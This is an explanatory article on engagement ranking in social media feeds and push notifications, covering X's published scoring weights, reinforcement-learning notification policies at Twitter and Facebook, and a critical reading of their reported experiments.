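# Feeds and notifications ranked for engagement: click prediction, long-horizon reinforcement learning and their social costs

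## How platforms choose what to show and when to notify

A feed is the list of posts that a social media app shows when a user opens it. A push notification is a short message that an app sends to the user's phone, often while the user is doing something else. Large platforms use recommender systems, software that picks items for each person from a much larger pool, to fill the feed and decide which notifications to send. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ranks feeds for more than 2 billion Facebook users, most of whom have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session.

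Most of these systems use a model to predict how a given user would respond to each item, and the platform favours the items with the best predicted responses. This works well for getting the next click but doesn't account for later effects. A user who gets ten tempting notifications in a day may open several and then turn them all off. Some platforms have therefore turned to reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to choose actions for their total effect over a sequence of decisions. However, an RL system accounts for later effects only as far as its designers measure them, and it may learn to change users rather than serve them if that yields more reward.

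### One post's way into a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code behind its default "For You" feed, so anyone can trace how the feed handles a single post. Suppose a cyclist posts a video of a mountain descent, and a user who does not follow the cyclist opens the app.

When the user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. X (2026) describes two main sources in the notes to its May 2026 code. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix finds posts from other accounts, so the cyclist's video can only come through Phoenix. Phoenix converts the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, converts each post into a similar list, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

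Next comes scoring. A neural network takes the user's history and the video and estimates the probability of fifteen separate events, among them that the user will like the video, reply to it, follow the cyclist or report the post. This is supervised prediction: engineers train the model on logged examples whose outcome they know, and adjust it until its estimates fit those outcomes. Fifteen probabilities do not yet make a ranking, so X multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

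score = weight 1 × P(event 1) + weight 2 × P(event 2) + …

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X published the weights it was using on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026) listed them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The table applies four of these weights to the cyclist's video and a post about local news, using invented probabilities.

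| Event | Weight | P, video | Adds to score | P, news post | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.0005 | −0.022 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00005 | −0.012 | 0.00001 | −0.002 |
| Total | | | 0.045 | | 0.096 |

The news post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. Ranking by likes alone would reverse the order.

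The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. Many people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A day after the release, X added an explanation to the code. According to Antipov's account of it, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. Because each weight reflects both how much X cares about an event and how rare the event is, the list alone does not show the company's priorities.

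X then adjusts the sum. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the August code with the help of AI, X multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account, which lowers the cyclist's video from 0.045 to 0.034. If the cyclist has another, higher-scoring post among the candidates, X also cuts the video's score to 62.5% of its value, so that no single author fills the feed. A further step spreads similar posts apart. X selects 50 of the few thousand candidates and shows 35. The extra 15 replace posts that fail a last check for spam, violence or deletion. The code that inserts ads can then reorder the posts, including the video, to keep ads away from unsuitable ones.

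People set the weights applied to the probabilities the model learns, and they keep changing them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, platforms often adjust such weights, and Twitter had already revised its own once after publishing an earlier formula. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's AI-assisted reading of the newest code, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in a release after 24 November. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell slightly relative to a like, from 86 times its weight to 79.

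The same release is relevant to a weakness of the whole approach, that authors can tailor their posts to the formula. X now labels posts that fish for replies and, according to its description of the label, predicted replies will not count towards such a post's rank. Mick could not confirm from the public code that this exclusion was in effect.

Every event on X's May list is a reaction to the post or its author. The score is therefore myopic, meaning that it is based only on the immediate response and not on whether the user comes back next week. Engineers can still account for longer-term outcomes indirectly, by running an A/B test (assigning users at random to two versions of a system and comparing them) and keeping the weights under which more people return.

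### One notification's way to a phone

Notifications begin with an event on the platform, whether or not the user has the app open. Suppose the user follows a local theatre's Page on Facebook and the theatre announces a new play. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, a public description last updated in March 2025, describes what happens next in seven steps.

The announcement generates a candidate notification. The system drops it if the user's settings exclude that kind of message, and otherwise applies what Meta calls integrity measures. Some notifications, such as those about comments on the user's own posts, then go straight to the notification tab inside Facebook. For others, including the theatre's announcement, the system first scores the notification on its type, its similarity to other items and how well it matches what the user tends to interact with, and then uses a set of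 predictions to decide whether to show it inside Facebook. If the user allows push notifications, the system repeats the scoring and predictions to decide whether to push the announcement to the user's phone. When the user opens the notification tab, the system puts new and recent items in order of score.

The predictions resemble X's and include the chance that the user will click the push, open the app after receiving it, react to the content behind it, or turn push notifications off. The inputs are mostly simple facts about the user's past behaviour, such as how many notifications of this type they have clicked and how long ago they were last active. Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system* likewise describes models that select the content a user is most likely to engage with. Meta's description of the Facebook system does not give the weights on these predictions, so outsiders cannot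 tell how many expected clicks outweigh one expected opt-out.

Facebook predicts both the chance that a user will turn off push notifications and the chance that a push will cause the user to do so. The distinction matters because someone who is about to abandon Facebook may turn notifications off whatever it sends, and withholding a push would not prevent that. The sender needs to know the difference that sending makes, called uplift, and Facebook and Instagram have moved towards estimating it for visits.

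Feeds and notifications use much the same prediction machinery, but the decision is different. A user who opens a feed has asked for something to look at, whereas a platform that sends a notification interrupts the user and has to guess whether they want anything at all. In *Push Notifications*, a survey of industry practice, Yan points out that people state what they want when they search and at least hint at it when they browse, but the platform has neither signal when it sends a push. A push also usually has room for only one item, and news or a limited offer soon goes stale.

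A notification system doesn't have to send anything, so it compares each score with a threshold. If the model doubled every probability by mistake, the system would send people far too many messages. The same mistake wouldn't change the ranking in a feed, which always has to show something and uses the scores only to order posts. In work that Yan describes, LinkedIn's engineers therefore checked more than whether their model put likely clicks above unlikely ones. They also divided the number of responses they observed by the number the model had predicted, and aimed for a ratio of 1.

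A user who dislikes a notification can withdraw the app's permission to send any. The platform then can't notify them even about things they want, such as a message from a friend. By contrast, a user who dislikes a post in a feed can scroll past it and will still see the feed at the next visit. Platforms call users who still allow notifications "reachable". One unwelcome notification usually does little harm, but if it leads a user to withdraw permission, the loss can last for years, and predicting clicks doesn't account for that loss.

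### The same decision in reinforcement learning

RL starts with the decision the system has to make, such as whether to send the theatre's announcement. Suppose the system makes one such decision a day about routine messages. The *state*, s, is what the system knows when it chooses: the time since the user's last visit, the number of recent notifications, and whether the user is still reachable. The *action*, a, is to send or to hold. The *reward*, r, is the number the system is trained to accumulate, here 1 if the user visits the app that day and 0 if not. After the action, the state changes to s′ and the system chooses again. A *policy*, π, is the rule that maps each state to an action.

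*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's platform for applied reinforcement learning in terms of these same states, actions, rewards and transitions from one state to the next. The reward is a weighted sum, like a feed score, and somebody has to choose the weights in both. The reward's weights multiply metrics that Facebook logged after each decision, while a feed score's weights multiply the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet.

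The system tries to maximise the discounted return, which adds up rewards over time and shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the horizon, which is how far ahead consequences count. If the system makes decisions daily, a visit 30 days from now counts for 0.74 of a visit today when γ = 0.99 and 0.04 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0, the system is myopic, meaning that only today counts.

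The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return the system can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The Bellman equation splits that value into two parts, the reward now and the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. For the best possible policy, the second part becomes the value of the best action available in the next state:

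Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ], with the maximum taken over the next actions a′

Some invented numbers show what the equation does. A reachable user visits on 40% of days when the system holds its routine messages, and on 42% when it sends one. Each routine message carries a 0.4% chance that the user disables notifications for good. After that, friends' messages no longer reach the phone either, and the user visits on only 30% of days. With γ = 0.99, a reachable user whom the system leaves in peace is worth 0.40 / (1 − 0.99) = 40 discounted visits, and an unreachable one 30. The two actions then compare as follows:

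Q(hold) = 0.40 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.00

Q(send) = 0.42 + 0.99 × (0.996 × 40 + 0.004 × 30) = 39.98

Holding narrowly beats sending. With γ = 0, the system compares only 0.42 for sending with 0.40 for holding, so it sends. Twitter's engineers have argued that a myopic system will always choose to send, because the harm comes later. Holding becomes the better choice only when γ reaches about 0.98, so a system with γ = 0.9 would still send every day, even though its designers might think it plans ahead. The calculation includes annoyance only as lost visits, so if the user found the messages maddening but never disabled them, sending would win at any γ.

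In practice, the system learns Q from a log, without being given these percentages. Each row of the log holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For every row, the system adds the reward to γ times its current estimate for the next state, then moves its estimate for the first state and action slightly towards this total. After many passes, the loss when a user disables notifications also lowers the estimates for the decisions that led up to it. Learning from a fixed log, without live trial and error, is called *offline RL*.

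Long-horizon reinforcement learning helps only if actions change something that later rewards depend on. Gauci and colleagues built a tool to check this before training by looking for a feature of the state that the actions altered and that also predicted reward. In the theatre example, whether the user is still reachable is such a feature. If there is no such feature, estimating the immediate reward of each action is enough.

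### Long horizons without reinforcement learning

"Supervised" does not mean "short-sighted". A supervised model predicts whatever outcome its engineers put in the training data, and that outcome can lie months away. Pinterest, in a 2018 system that Yan summarises, wanted to know how many notifications a week each user should get. For a user u and a weekly volume k, it estimated

value(u, k) = P(unsubscribe) × activity after unsubscribing + P(stay) × activity while subscribed

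Separate supervised models supplied the parts. One predicted how many days a user would be active in the fifth week after unsubscribing, a delay that let behaviour settle without making data collection take too long.

To avoid confusing cause and effect, Pinterest gave each user a randomly chosen weekly limit on notifications and trained its unsubscribe model on that limit rather than on the number received. Someone who unsubscribes on Monday receives very few notifications that week, so a model trained on the number received would have wrongly predicted that sending fewer makes people more likely to unsubscribe. The finished system sent 6 to 24% fewer notifications, while the share that users clicked rose by 11 to 31%.

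Twitter's engineers looked further ahead in 2022, training a network to predict how a daily cap on notifications would affect a user's logins two months later and whether notifications could still reach that user. They reasoned that people might respond eagerly to more notifications at first and then become less responsive. Combined with caps set for whole groups of less active users, the method raised daily active users (people who open the platform on a given day) by 0.62% on iPhones and 0.39% on Android phones, with no significant loss of reachable users.

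Each company was choosing a single limit and could wait to see its effects. Decisions about individual notifications are harder to judge this way, because a system may make hundreds of them about one user in two months, and a single measurement at the end does not show which ones mattered. The main thing RL adds is a way to divide the later outcome among the separate decisions, using the Bellman equation. How much weight the system gives to long-term effects depends on γ and the reward. With γ = 0, an RL system considers only the immediate result, as a click predictor does.

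## Twitter's test of sending everything against planning ahead

Twitter tried both approaches on its own users, and O'Brien, Wu and colleagues reported the results in *Should I send this notification?* (2022). The notifications recommended posts. At intervals, the system gathered and ranked candidate posts for each user who had not yet reached a daily limit on notifications. It then decided whether to send the top-ranked post or nothing, and the experiment compared rules for making this decision.

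### Why a myopic system always sends

The system earned a reward of 1 for each notification that a user opened and 0 for each one ignored. Not sending a notification also earned 0. The objective was the discounted sum of these rewards over all of a user's notifications.

Let p be the chance that the user opens the post if the system sends it. When γ = 0, only the current reward counts, and the two actions compare as follows:

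Q(send) = p

Q(hold) = 0

Since p is never zero, sending a notification always scores higher than not sending it, for every user and every post, even if only one person in ten thousand would open it. Better predictions of p don't help, because the system sends the notification whatever the value of p.

The argument depends on sending carrying no penalty. If engineers subtract a penalty c from the reward for every notification, the expected reward for sending is p − c, and a myopic system sends only when p is greater than c. With c = 0.02, it would hold back a post that the user has a 1% chance of opening. A penalty can therefore restrain a myopic system, but someone has to choose c, and the right value depends on later effects that the system does not estimate.

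The choice to reward opens also matters. If the reward counted visits to the app, holding a notification back would no longer have a reward of 0, because many users visit without one. A myopic system would then send a notification only when doing so raised the chance of a visit.

Twitter's usual rule worked much like a penalty on sending. The system sent a post only if its predicted chance of being opened exceeded a threshold k, with a separate k for each of six types of user. Twitter sorted users into these types by how they treated notifications, such as whether they opened a large share of them. Engineers chose the thresholds using A/B tests that measured daily active users (DAU), reachability and the open rate. The thresholds therefore reflected some of what happened after a user's immediate response, although the model predicted only that response.

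O'Brien and colleagues objected that Twitter rarely repeated these tests because they took so much work. If engineers changed the ranking model, the old thresholds could stay in place long after they stopped being the best ones. O'Brien's team wanted to calculate the thresholds from a model of how users react over time.

### How disabling changes the calculation

A small example with invented numbers shows when planning ahead helps. Half of the candidate posts are strong, with a 10% chance of being opened, and half are weak, with a 0.5% chance. Each ignored notification carries a 0.2% chance that the user permanently disables notifications, which ends all future opens. As in Twitter's objective, γ applies per candidate rather than per day.

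A system that always sends gets an average of (0.10 + 0.005) / 2 = 0.0525 opens per candidate. The user ignores the other 94.75%, so the chance of losing the user at each step is 0.002 × 0.9475 = 0.001895. If V is the value of carrying on with a reachable user, then

V = 0.0525 + γ × (1 − 0.001895) × V

V = 0.0525 / (1 − 0.998105γ)

A system that sends only the strong posts gets 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 opens per candidate. Its chance of losing the user is 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.0009, so

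V = 0.05 / (1 − 0.9991γ)

| γ | Always send | Send only strong posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0525 | 0.0500 |
| 0.5 | 0.0525 / 0.50095 = 0.105 | 0.05 / 0.50045 = 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.0525 / 0.011876 = 4.42 | 0.05 / 0.010891 = 4.59 |

Being selective wins at γ = 0.99 and loses at γ = 0.5. The order changes at about γ = 0.981.

The same result holds for a single weak post. Sending it gains an expected 0.005 opens. The user ignores it 99.5% of the time and, in 0.2% of those cases, disables notifications, so the selective system loses a future worth 4.59 opens. With γ = 0.99, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.002 × 4.59 = 0.009, nearly twice the gain. With γ = 0.5, future opens count for so little that the expected loss is about 0.0001.

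However, the advantage of holding back is small and depends on how often a rare event happens. If the chance of disabling were 0.1% instead of 0.2%, always sending would score higher even at γ = 0.99, by 4.80 to 4.79. An engineer would have to measure the disabling rate very precisely to know which rule was better.

### A model of trust and habituation

O'Brien and colleagues say that one reason to plan ahead is that users might turn notifications off, but the user in their model never does this and only becomes more or less likely to open the next notification. The idea is that people who open several notifications in a row learn to trust that Twitter sends things worth seeing, while people who keep getting irrelevant ones learn to ignore them. Researchers have found a similar habituation to online ads, known as "ad blindness", in which people stop noticing the ads.

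To measure this, the team used logs showing which notifications each user received and which they opened. They split each user's history into two halves and calculated the user's normal open rate from the first. In the second half, they tracked the user's *streak*, s, the number of notifications in a row that the user has opened (a positive number) or ignored (a negative one). Someone who has opened the last three has s = 3. If they ignore the next one, s becomes −1.

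For each type of user and each streak, the team then compared the opens they observed with the opens they would expect from the same users' normal rates:

f = observed opens / expected opens

For example, suppose users of one type received 1,000 notifications while on a streak of 3, and their normal rates implied 100 opens. If they opened 150, f is 1.5, and the model multiplies their chance of opening the next notification by 1.5. In Twitter's data, all six types opened more than usual after a run of opens and less than usual after a run of ignored notifications. The team also required f to keep rising with longer positive streaks and falling with longer negative ones, partly because long runs of opens were rare and the data on them noisy.

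These figures are correlations, and the planning method requires estimates of what the notifications caused. Comparing users with their own normal rate removes the most obvious problem, that keen users are more often on positive streaks, but others remain. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who ignores all notifications on weekdays and opens all of them at weekends. That user's streaks would predict the next response well without influencing it.

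An out-of-date normal rate can have the same effect. Suppose every user in a group had a 10% open rate in the first half of the log, but half of them have since drifted to 5% and half to 15%. Three-quarters of the users who have just opened a notification belong to the 15% group, so on average users who have just opened one open the next 12.5% of the time. The method would give f = 1.25 even if no notification had changed anyone's behaviour.

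The team dealt with this by assuming that only a fraction κ of the correlation was causal:

adjusted f = 1 + κ × (f − 1)

With κ = 0.2, a measured factor of 1.5 shrinks to 1.1. With κ = 0, every factor becomes 1, and the system goes back to sending everything, even if γ is 0.99.

The team could not determine the right value of κ from the logs. Most of the logs came from a period when Twitter sent every post up to the daily limit, and they did not include the times when the system chose to send nothing. The team therefore tried several values on live users. They then proposed making some decisions at random and logging the notifications that Twitter did not send, so that they could measure the causal effect and drop κ.

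### Planning with the model

Once the team had f and κ, they could calculate the action values. Let q be the ranking model's estimate that the user will open this post, multiplied by the adjusted f. Let V(s) be the value of carrying on from streak s, with s⁺ the streak after an open and s⁻ the streak after an ignored notification. In simplified notation, the two equations are

Q(send) = q × [1 + γV(s⁺)] + (1 − q) × γV(s⁻)

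Q(hold) = γV(s)

If the system sends, the user either opens the post, which earns 1 and improves the streak, or ignores it, which earns nothing and worsens the streak. If the system holds, nothing changes except that one opportunity has passed. Setting the two values equal gives the lowest chance of an open at which sending is worthwhile:

q* = γ[V(s) − V(s⁻)] / (1 + γ[V(s⁺) − V(s⁻)])

Suppose the future is worth 5.00 opens at the user's current streak, 5.02 if the user opens the next notification and 4.95 if the user ignores it. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0495 / 1.0693, or 4.6%. The threshold is higher when one bad notification would do more damage to the user's trust.

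The team solved the equations by setting the value to zero at a point far in the future and working backwards. They searched for the threshold for every combination of user type and streak and stored the results in a table. The calculation took a few minutes on an ordinary computer. When the live system had a post to send, it looked up the user's threshold and compared it with the predicted chance of an open.

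In operation, the RL system was therefore very similar to the rule it was meant to replace, since both compared a prediction with a threshold. The RL threshold also depended on how the user had responded to recent notifications, and the team could recalculate it from new logs, with new A/B tests needed only to choose κ. Because both rules depended on the actual size of the prediction, Twitter corrected its predictions daily against the previous 24 hours of responses.

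The calculation was fast partly because it treated each future decision as a choice between sending and holding an average post, when the real system could look at each post first. This shortcut slightly undervalues the future. In the disabling example, it would value a reachable user at 4.42 opens instead of 4.59 and lower the threshold from 0.90% to 0.87%, which would not change any decision.

A more serious limitation is that the user model doesn't track time. Three ignored notifications have the same effect whether they arrive in one morning or over two weeks. Holding a notification back also leaves the streak unchanged. Someone who has ignored ten in a row is still at −10 after a month without notifications, so the model can't represent the benefit of a break, although it can represent the harm of another unwanted notification.

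The approach is called *model-based* RL because the team first built a model of the user and then calculated the best policy for it. LinkedIn and Douyin have used *model-free* methods, which learn from logged behaviour when to send notifications, without modelling how the user changes.

### The 33-day test

Twitter randomly assigned users to different rules and kept each user under the same rule for 33 days, because an early improvement might later reverse. Some groups got Twitter's usual threshold rule as the baseline. Others got every top-ranked post up to the daily limit, which is what a system with γ = 0 would choose. The rest got an RL policy with κ set to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. In some groups the team also raised the daily limit by one or two notifications.

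The table shows changes relative to the threshold rule. The total opens column is calculated from the reported sends and open rates, and the other figures come from O'Brien and colleagues.

| Rule | Daily limit | Sends | Open rate | Total opens | DAU | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | unchanged | +16.78% | −11.97% | +2.8% | +0.41% | +0.08% |
| Send everything | +1 | +22.10% | −14.40% | +4.5% | +0.46% | 0.00% |
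| Send everything | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +5.6% | +0.50% | −0.08% |
| RL, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +1.7% | +0.20% | +0.09% |
| RL, κ = 0.4 | unchanged | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.5% | −0.34% | +0.10% |
| RL, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | +0.2% | −0.22% | +0.08% |

The reported changes in sends, open rate and DAU were all statistically significant at the 1% level, except the 0.20% rise, which was significant at the 5% level. No change in reachability was significant.

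The best RL policy, with κ = 0.2, beat the threshold rule on every measure that showed a significant change. It sent fewer notifications, users opened a larger share of them, and slightly more people used Twitter each day. O'Brien and colleagues emphasised this result, which supports their claim that a calculated threshold can replace a hand-tuned one.

The 0.20% gain in DAU warrants caution. It was the best of three RL results, and the other two policies lost users. The best policy also had a higher daily limit than the baseline, and no group combined the usual threshold with a higher limit. The higher limit may account for part of the gain, since raising the limit by two when Twitter sent everything added 0.09 percentage points to DAU. The limit and κ also varied together, so it is impossible to tell whether the other two policies did worse because they assumed a larger causal effect or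 because they had lower limits.

The results also varied between types of user. Sending everything did not raise opens in proportion to sends for any type, and the extra notifications produced relatively few opens for the two least active types. For one of the middle types, an RL policy got more opens from fewer notifications. The RL policies with higher limits did less well for types 1 and 2.

In *Is now a good time?*, a conference poster on the same work, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues judged that the method did poorly for the two least active types of user, 5 and 6, possibly because there was less data on them. The paper had instead reported some of the method's best trade-offs among less active users. Both judgements could be correct if the policy held back so many notifications from these users that the open rate improved while total opens fell.

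The poster also reports a result for a version with κ = 0.2 that the team had tuned to focus on the types of user for whom the model worked well. DAU rose by 2.3%, far more than in any other group, but this version sent 17.95% more notifications than the baseline and its open rate fell by 13.22%. Those figures imply only about 2.4% more opens, fewer than when Twitter sent everything, so the large gain in daily users is hard to explain. The 2.3% may cover only some types of user. Either way, this version sent more notifications than the baseline, so its result is not evidence that people come back more often when they get fewer.

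### Was sending everything costly?

The test gives little support to the idea that failing to plan ahead loses users. Sending everything raised daily active users by 0.41 to 0.50%, at least twice the gain of the best RL policy. It also produced more opens in total, even though opens were the reward the RL policies were trained to maximise. The clearest comparison is between the two groups whose daily limit went up by two. In those groups, the RL policy sent about 25% fewer notifications than the system that sent everything, and got 3.6% fewer opens and 0.3% fewer daily active users.

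Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an unwanted notification matters. The extra notifications in the groups that got everything produced opens at only about a fifth of the usual rate, so most of them interrupted someone for nothing, which DAU doesn't measure. A company that cared only about daily users would have chosen to send everything, but adding a modest penalty for each interruption might have made the RL policy preferable.

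The system that sent everything was also less short-sighted than the theory suggests, because it was still subject to the daily cap described in the previous section. *A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume* (2022) explains that Twitter chose this cap for its effect on reachability as well as on logins, so it already took account of some of the harm that a myopic system ignores. The test therefore compared three ways of choosing notifications within the cap. O'Brien and colleagues argued that a good enough policy would make such a cap unnecessary. Someone following a breaking story, for instance, might want many notifications that day and very few the next, which a fixed cap can't provide.

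The length of the test also matters, because few people disable notifications in any given month. Reachability in the groups that got everything went from +0.08% to 0.00% to −0.08% as the limit rose, as one would expect if more notifications led more people to disable them. But with so few people doing so, the differences could easily be chance.

Even a real difference of this size would take a long time to matter. At the higher limit, reachability was 0.17 percentage points better under the RL policy than under sending everything. If this gap were real and grew by the same amount every 33 days, and if users who disable notifications visited a quarter less often, as in the previous section's invented example, the system that sent everything would lose about 0.04% of its daily users each period. Its 0.3% lead would take nearly eight months to disappear. A 33-day test is too short to rule out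 such a reversal, and the effect did change sign in Facebook's year-long experiment with fewer notifications.

Habituation should show up sooner than disabling, since it can affect the next notification. The open rate fell by 12 to 16% when Twitter sent everything, but this is weak evidence of habituation. The threshold rule held back the posts that users were least likely to open, so sending them too would lower the average even if nobody's habits changed. Separating the two effects would require comparing how users in different groups responded to equally promising posts, and O'Brien and colleagues did not report that comparison.

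The choice of reward may explain why more selective policies lost daily users. Total opens rose by up to 5.6% when Twitter sent everything, but DAU rose by only 0.5%, which suggests that most of the extra opens came from people who would have used Twitter that day anyway. A policy that maximises opens counts these the same as opens that bring someone back. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that opens were not their real objective, because people can open a notification without getting anything out of it. They also noted that the right γ might be very close to 1 if the goal were to keep people using Twitter a year later, but that such a long horizon was hard to measure and optimise. They described their own horizon as several days and did not report the γ they used.

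The always-send argument is still logically valid, but the test shows that sending everything can do well on a company's main metrics for at least a month if something else limits the number of notifications.

### After Twitter became X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. It is not publicly known whether the company still uses the RL policy. X's *Notifications Recommendations*, a public description of the system that was online in mid-2026, mentions neither reinforcement learning nor a long-term objective.

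According to that description, the system starts with about 1,400 candidate posts for each user. A simple model cuts these to 50, and a larger one ranks them by how likely the user is to open the notification and then engage with the post, for example by liking or replying. For new and infrequent users, who have left little data, the system also uses a model of the post's general quality. Filters then remove posts that are very short, sensitive or likely to attract abuse reports. X's published notification code also contains a main ranking model that predicts opens and engagement. SpaceXAI, the AI developer that publishes the newer code based on the Grok language model, describes that code only as powering the For You feed, so it does not help explain how notifications are ranked.

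The system's inputs still include some of what the streak model tried to measure. Among them is how often the user has opened or dismissed notifications over the past 3, 7, 14 and 28 days, so the ranking model can learn that someone who has been dismissing them will probably dismiss the next one too. This predicts habituation but doesn't estimate how much one more notification would add to it. X also says it may use recent engagement to decide when to send fewer recommendations, and that it records when someone disables notifications after clicking on one. It doesn't explain how either affects the decision to send.

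## Facebook and Instagram move from predicted clicks to the added value of sending

Twitter's RL policy earned the same reward for every open, including opens by people who would have used the app that day anyway. Facebook had tried to avoid this problem four years earlier by building a new notification system on Horizon, its RL platform. The system compared the value of sending a notification with the value of not sending it, and replaced a filter based on predicted responses. Instagram later made a similar comparison without RL.

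### Horizon's choice between sending and dropping

Facebook's old filter used supervised models to predict whether a person would click a notification and whether it would lead to a "meaningful interaction". It combined these predictions into a weighted score and dropped notifications that scored too low. Gauci and colleagues described the replacement in 2018 and revised their account in 2019. They pointed out that some effects appear long after the decision and that others can't be traced to a particular notification. When it released Horizon, Facebook said that someone who visits several times a day may not need a notification about a post they would have seen anyway, while a less active person might miss the post without one.

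The new system was a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values. It treated each person's candidate notifications as a sequence. When a candidate arrived, such as a friend's new photo, the state consisted of features of the person and the candidate, and the actions were to send it or drop it. The reward measured the person's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for sending the notification. The next state came from the person's next candidate, and the Bellman equation included later rewards in the value of the earlier decision.

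The network produces a value for each action, and the system applies this rule:

send if sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when sending and dropping are equally good. The rule's threshold is above 0.5, so sending must be better than dropping by a minimum amount. The table shows two people with invented values and a threshold of 0.52.

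| Person | Q(send) | Q(drop) | Difference | Sigmoid | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits several times a day | 9.52 | 9.50 | 0.02 | 0.505 | Drop |
| Visits about once a week | 2.30 | 2.10 | 0.20 | 0.550 | Send |

The frequent visitor has much higher values because they will use Facebook a lot whatever the system does. That activity counts towards both values, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. Facebook's announcement said the reward was for engagement with posts that people would otherwise miss, but no platform can observe what a particular person would have missed. Rewarding activity in general and then subtracting avoids this problem, provided that the log contains enough examples of both actions for similar people.

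### Steady volume and daily retraining

Engineers used a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a feedback method common in industrial machinery, to adjust the threshold and keep the balance of sends and drops close to that of the old system. Such a controller responds to the current gap between the actual and target volume, the gap that has built up over time, and how fast the gap is changing.

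This made the comparison with the old filter fairer, since the new system couldn't do better just by sending more. It also limited what planning ahead could achieve. If the network's estimate of the harm from notifications rose, Q(send) would fall for everyone, and the controller would lower the threshold until the volume recovered. The controller would offset the penalty for sending in the same way. The RL system could change who received notifications and which ones they got, but people at Facebook largely set the total.

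Horizon's first training data came from decisions made by the old system. A click filter rarely sends notifications with a low predicted click rate, so its log contains little evidence of what happens when someone receives them. The network still assigns them a value, which may be far too high, and choosing the "best next action" in the Bellman equation tends to select these overestimates. Researchers call this problem in offline RL *extrapolation error*.

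Facebook dealt with it by deploying the network to a fraction of users and retraining it every day on the results of its own decisions, including some exploratory ones. If the network overvalued one kind of notification, it would send more of that kind, and the next day's data would show that they had little effect. Each update used batches of tens of millions of transitions from one state to the next.

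In a live A/B test, the RL system at first performed as well as the system it was meant to replace, then outperformed it. Gauci and colleagues attributed the improvement to retraining, which is plausible. But a policy that gave up some activity now for more later would produce a similar pattern even without retraining.

### What Facebook found

Gauci and colleagues reported a "significant improvement" in activity and meaningful interactions for certain types of notification, but gave no effect sizes and published no data on users' wellbeing or how many people disabled notifications. Using an unspecified Facebook dataset, they estimated offline that an RL policy would earn about 1.5 to 1.8 times the reward of the policy that produced the logged data. Such an estimate helps engineers decide whether a policy is worth testing, but doesn't measure how it performs in use.

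A separate DQN handled notifications to people who manage Facebook Pages, such as the theatre's Page in the earlier example. Earlier supervised models, which predicted how likely these administrators were to be interested and to respond, had increased activity but always reduced notification quality, for instance by lowering the click-through rate (CTR). The DQN used hundreds of features and several weeks of data to identify administrators who would stay active over the long term if Facebook notified them. Daily, weekly and monthly metrics improved without a loss of quality, but the paper again gives no figures.

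In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a DQN to choose how many promotional notifications to schedule for each person the next day. The network chose from six frequencies, and its reward combined two daily metrics, minus a penalty proportional to the number scheduled. The team tested the system against Facebook's existing hand-written rules on five types of notification, with around 50 million users for each.

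The daily metrics rose by 6.6 to 17.2% for four of the types and did not change for the fifth. Volume fell by 5 to 7.6% for three types and rose by 0.9% and 6.3% for the other two. For one type, the team also compared users by how active they were:

| Activity | Notifications | Daily metric 1 | Daily metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | −20.6% | +12.3% | +0.04% |
| Medium | −15.9% | +16.5% | +0.03% |
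| Low | −10.8% | +3.8% | +0.11% |

The most active users had their notifications cut the most, as one would expect if many of those notifications had added little. However, Liu and colleagues grouped users by their activity during the experiment, which the notifications could have changed, so the groups may not be strictly comparable. They also didn't name the two metrics that rose by 12% and 0.04%, and the significance of those increases depends heavily on whether the metrics measured clicks or visits.

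The horizon was short for a system meant to plan ahead. The team tried discount factors (γ) from 0.25 to 0.9 and chose among them by live experiment. With daily decisions, a reward a week away counts for 48% of its value when γ = 0.9 and for almost nothing when γ = 0.25. In the first section's invented example, the rare but lasting loss of a user who disables notifications changed the decision only when γ reached about 0.98. Runs without a penalty for sending got worse results per notification, and the team had to stop them early. Planning over a few days therefore did not remove the need for a penalty.

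Liu and colleagues also gave a reason why planning ahead might lead a platform to send more notifications. For a short-sighted system, notifying an inactive person may never be worthwhile, but a system that plans ahead might send several waves of notifications to turn that person into a regular user. Any gain would come from changing the person's habits, and the reward did not measure whether the person was better off.

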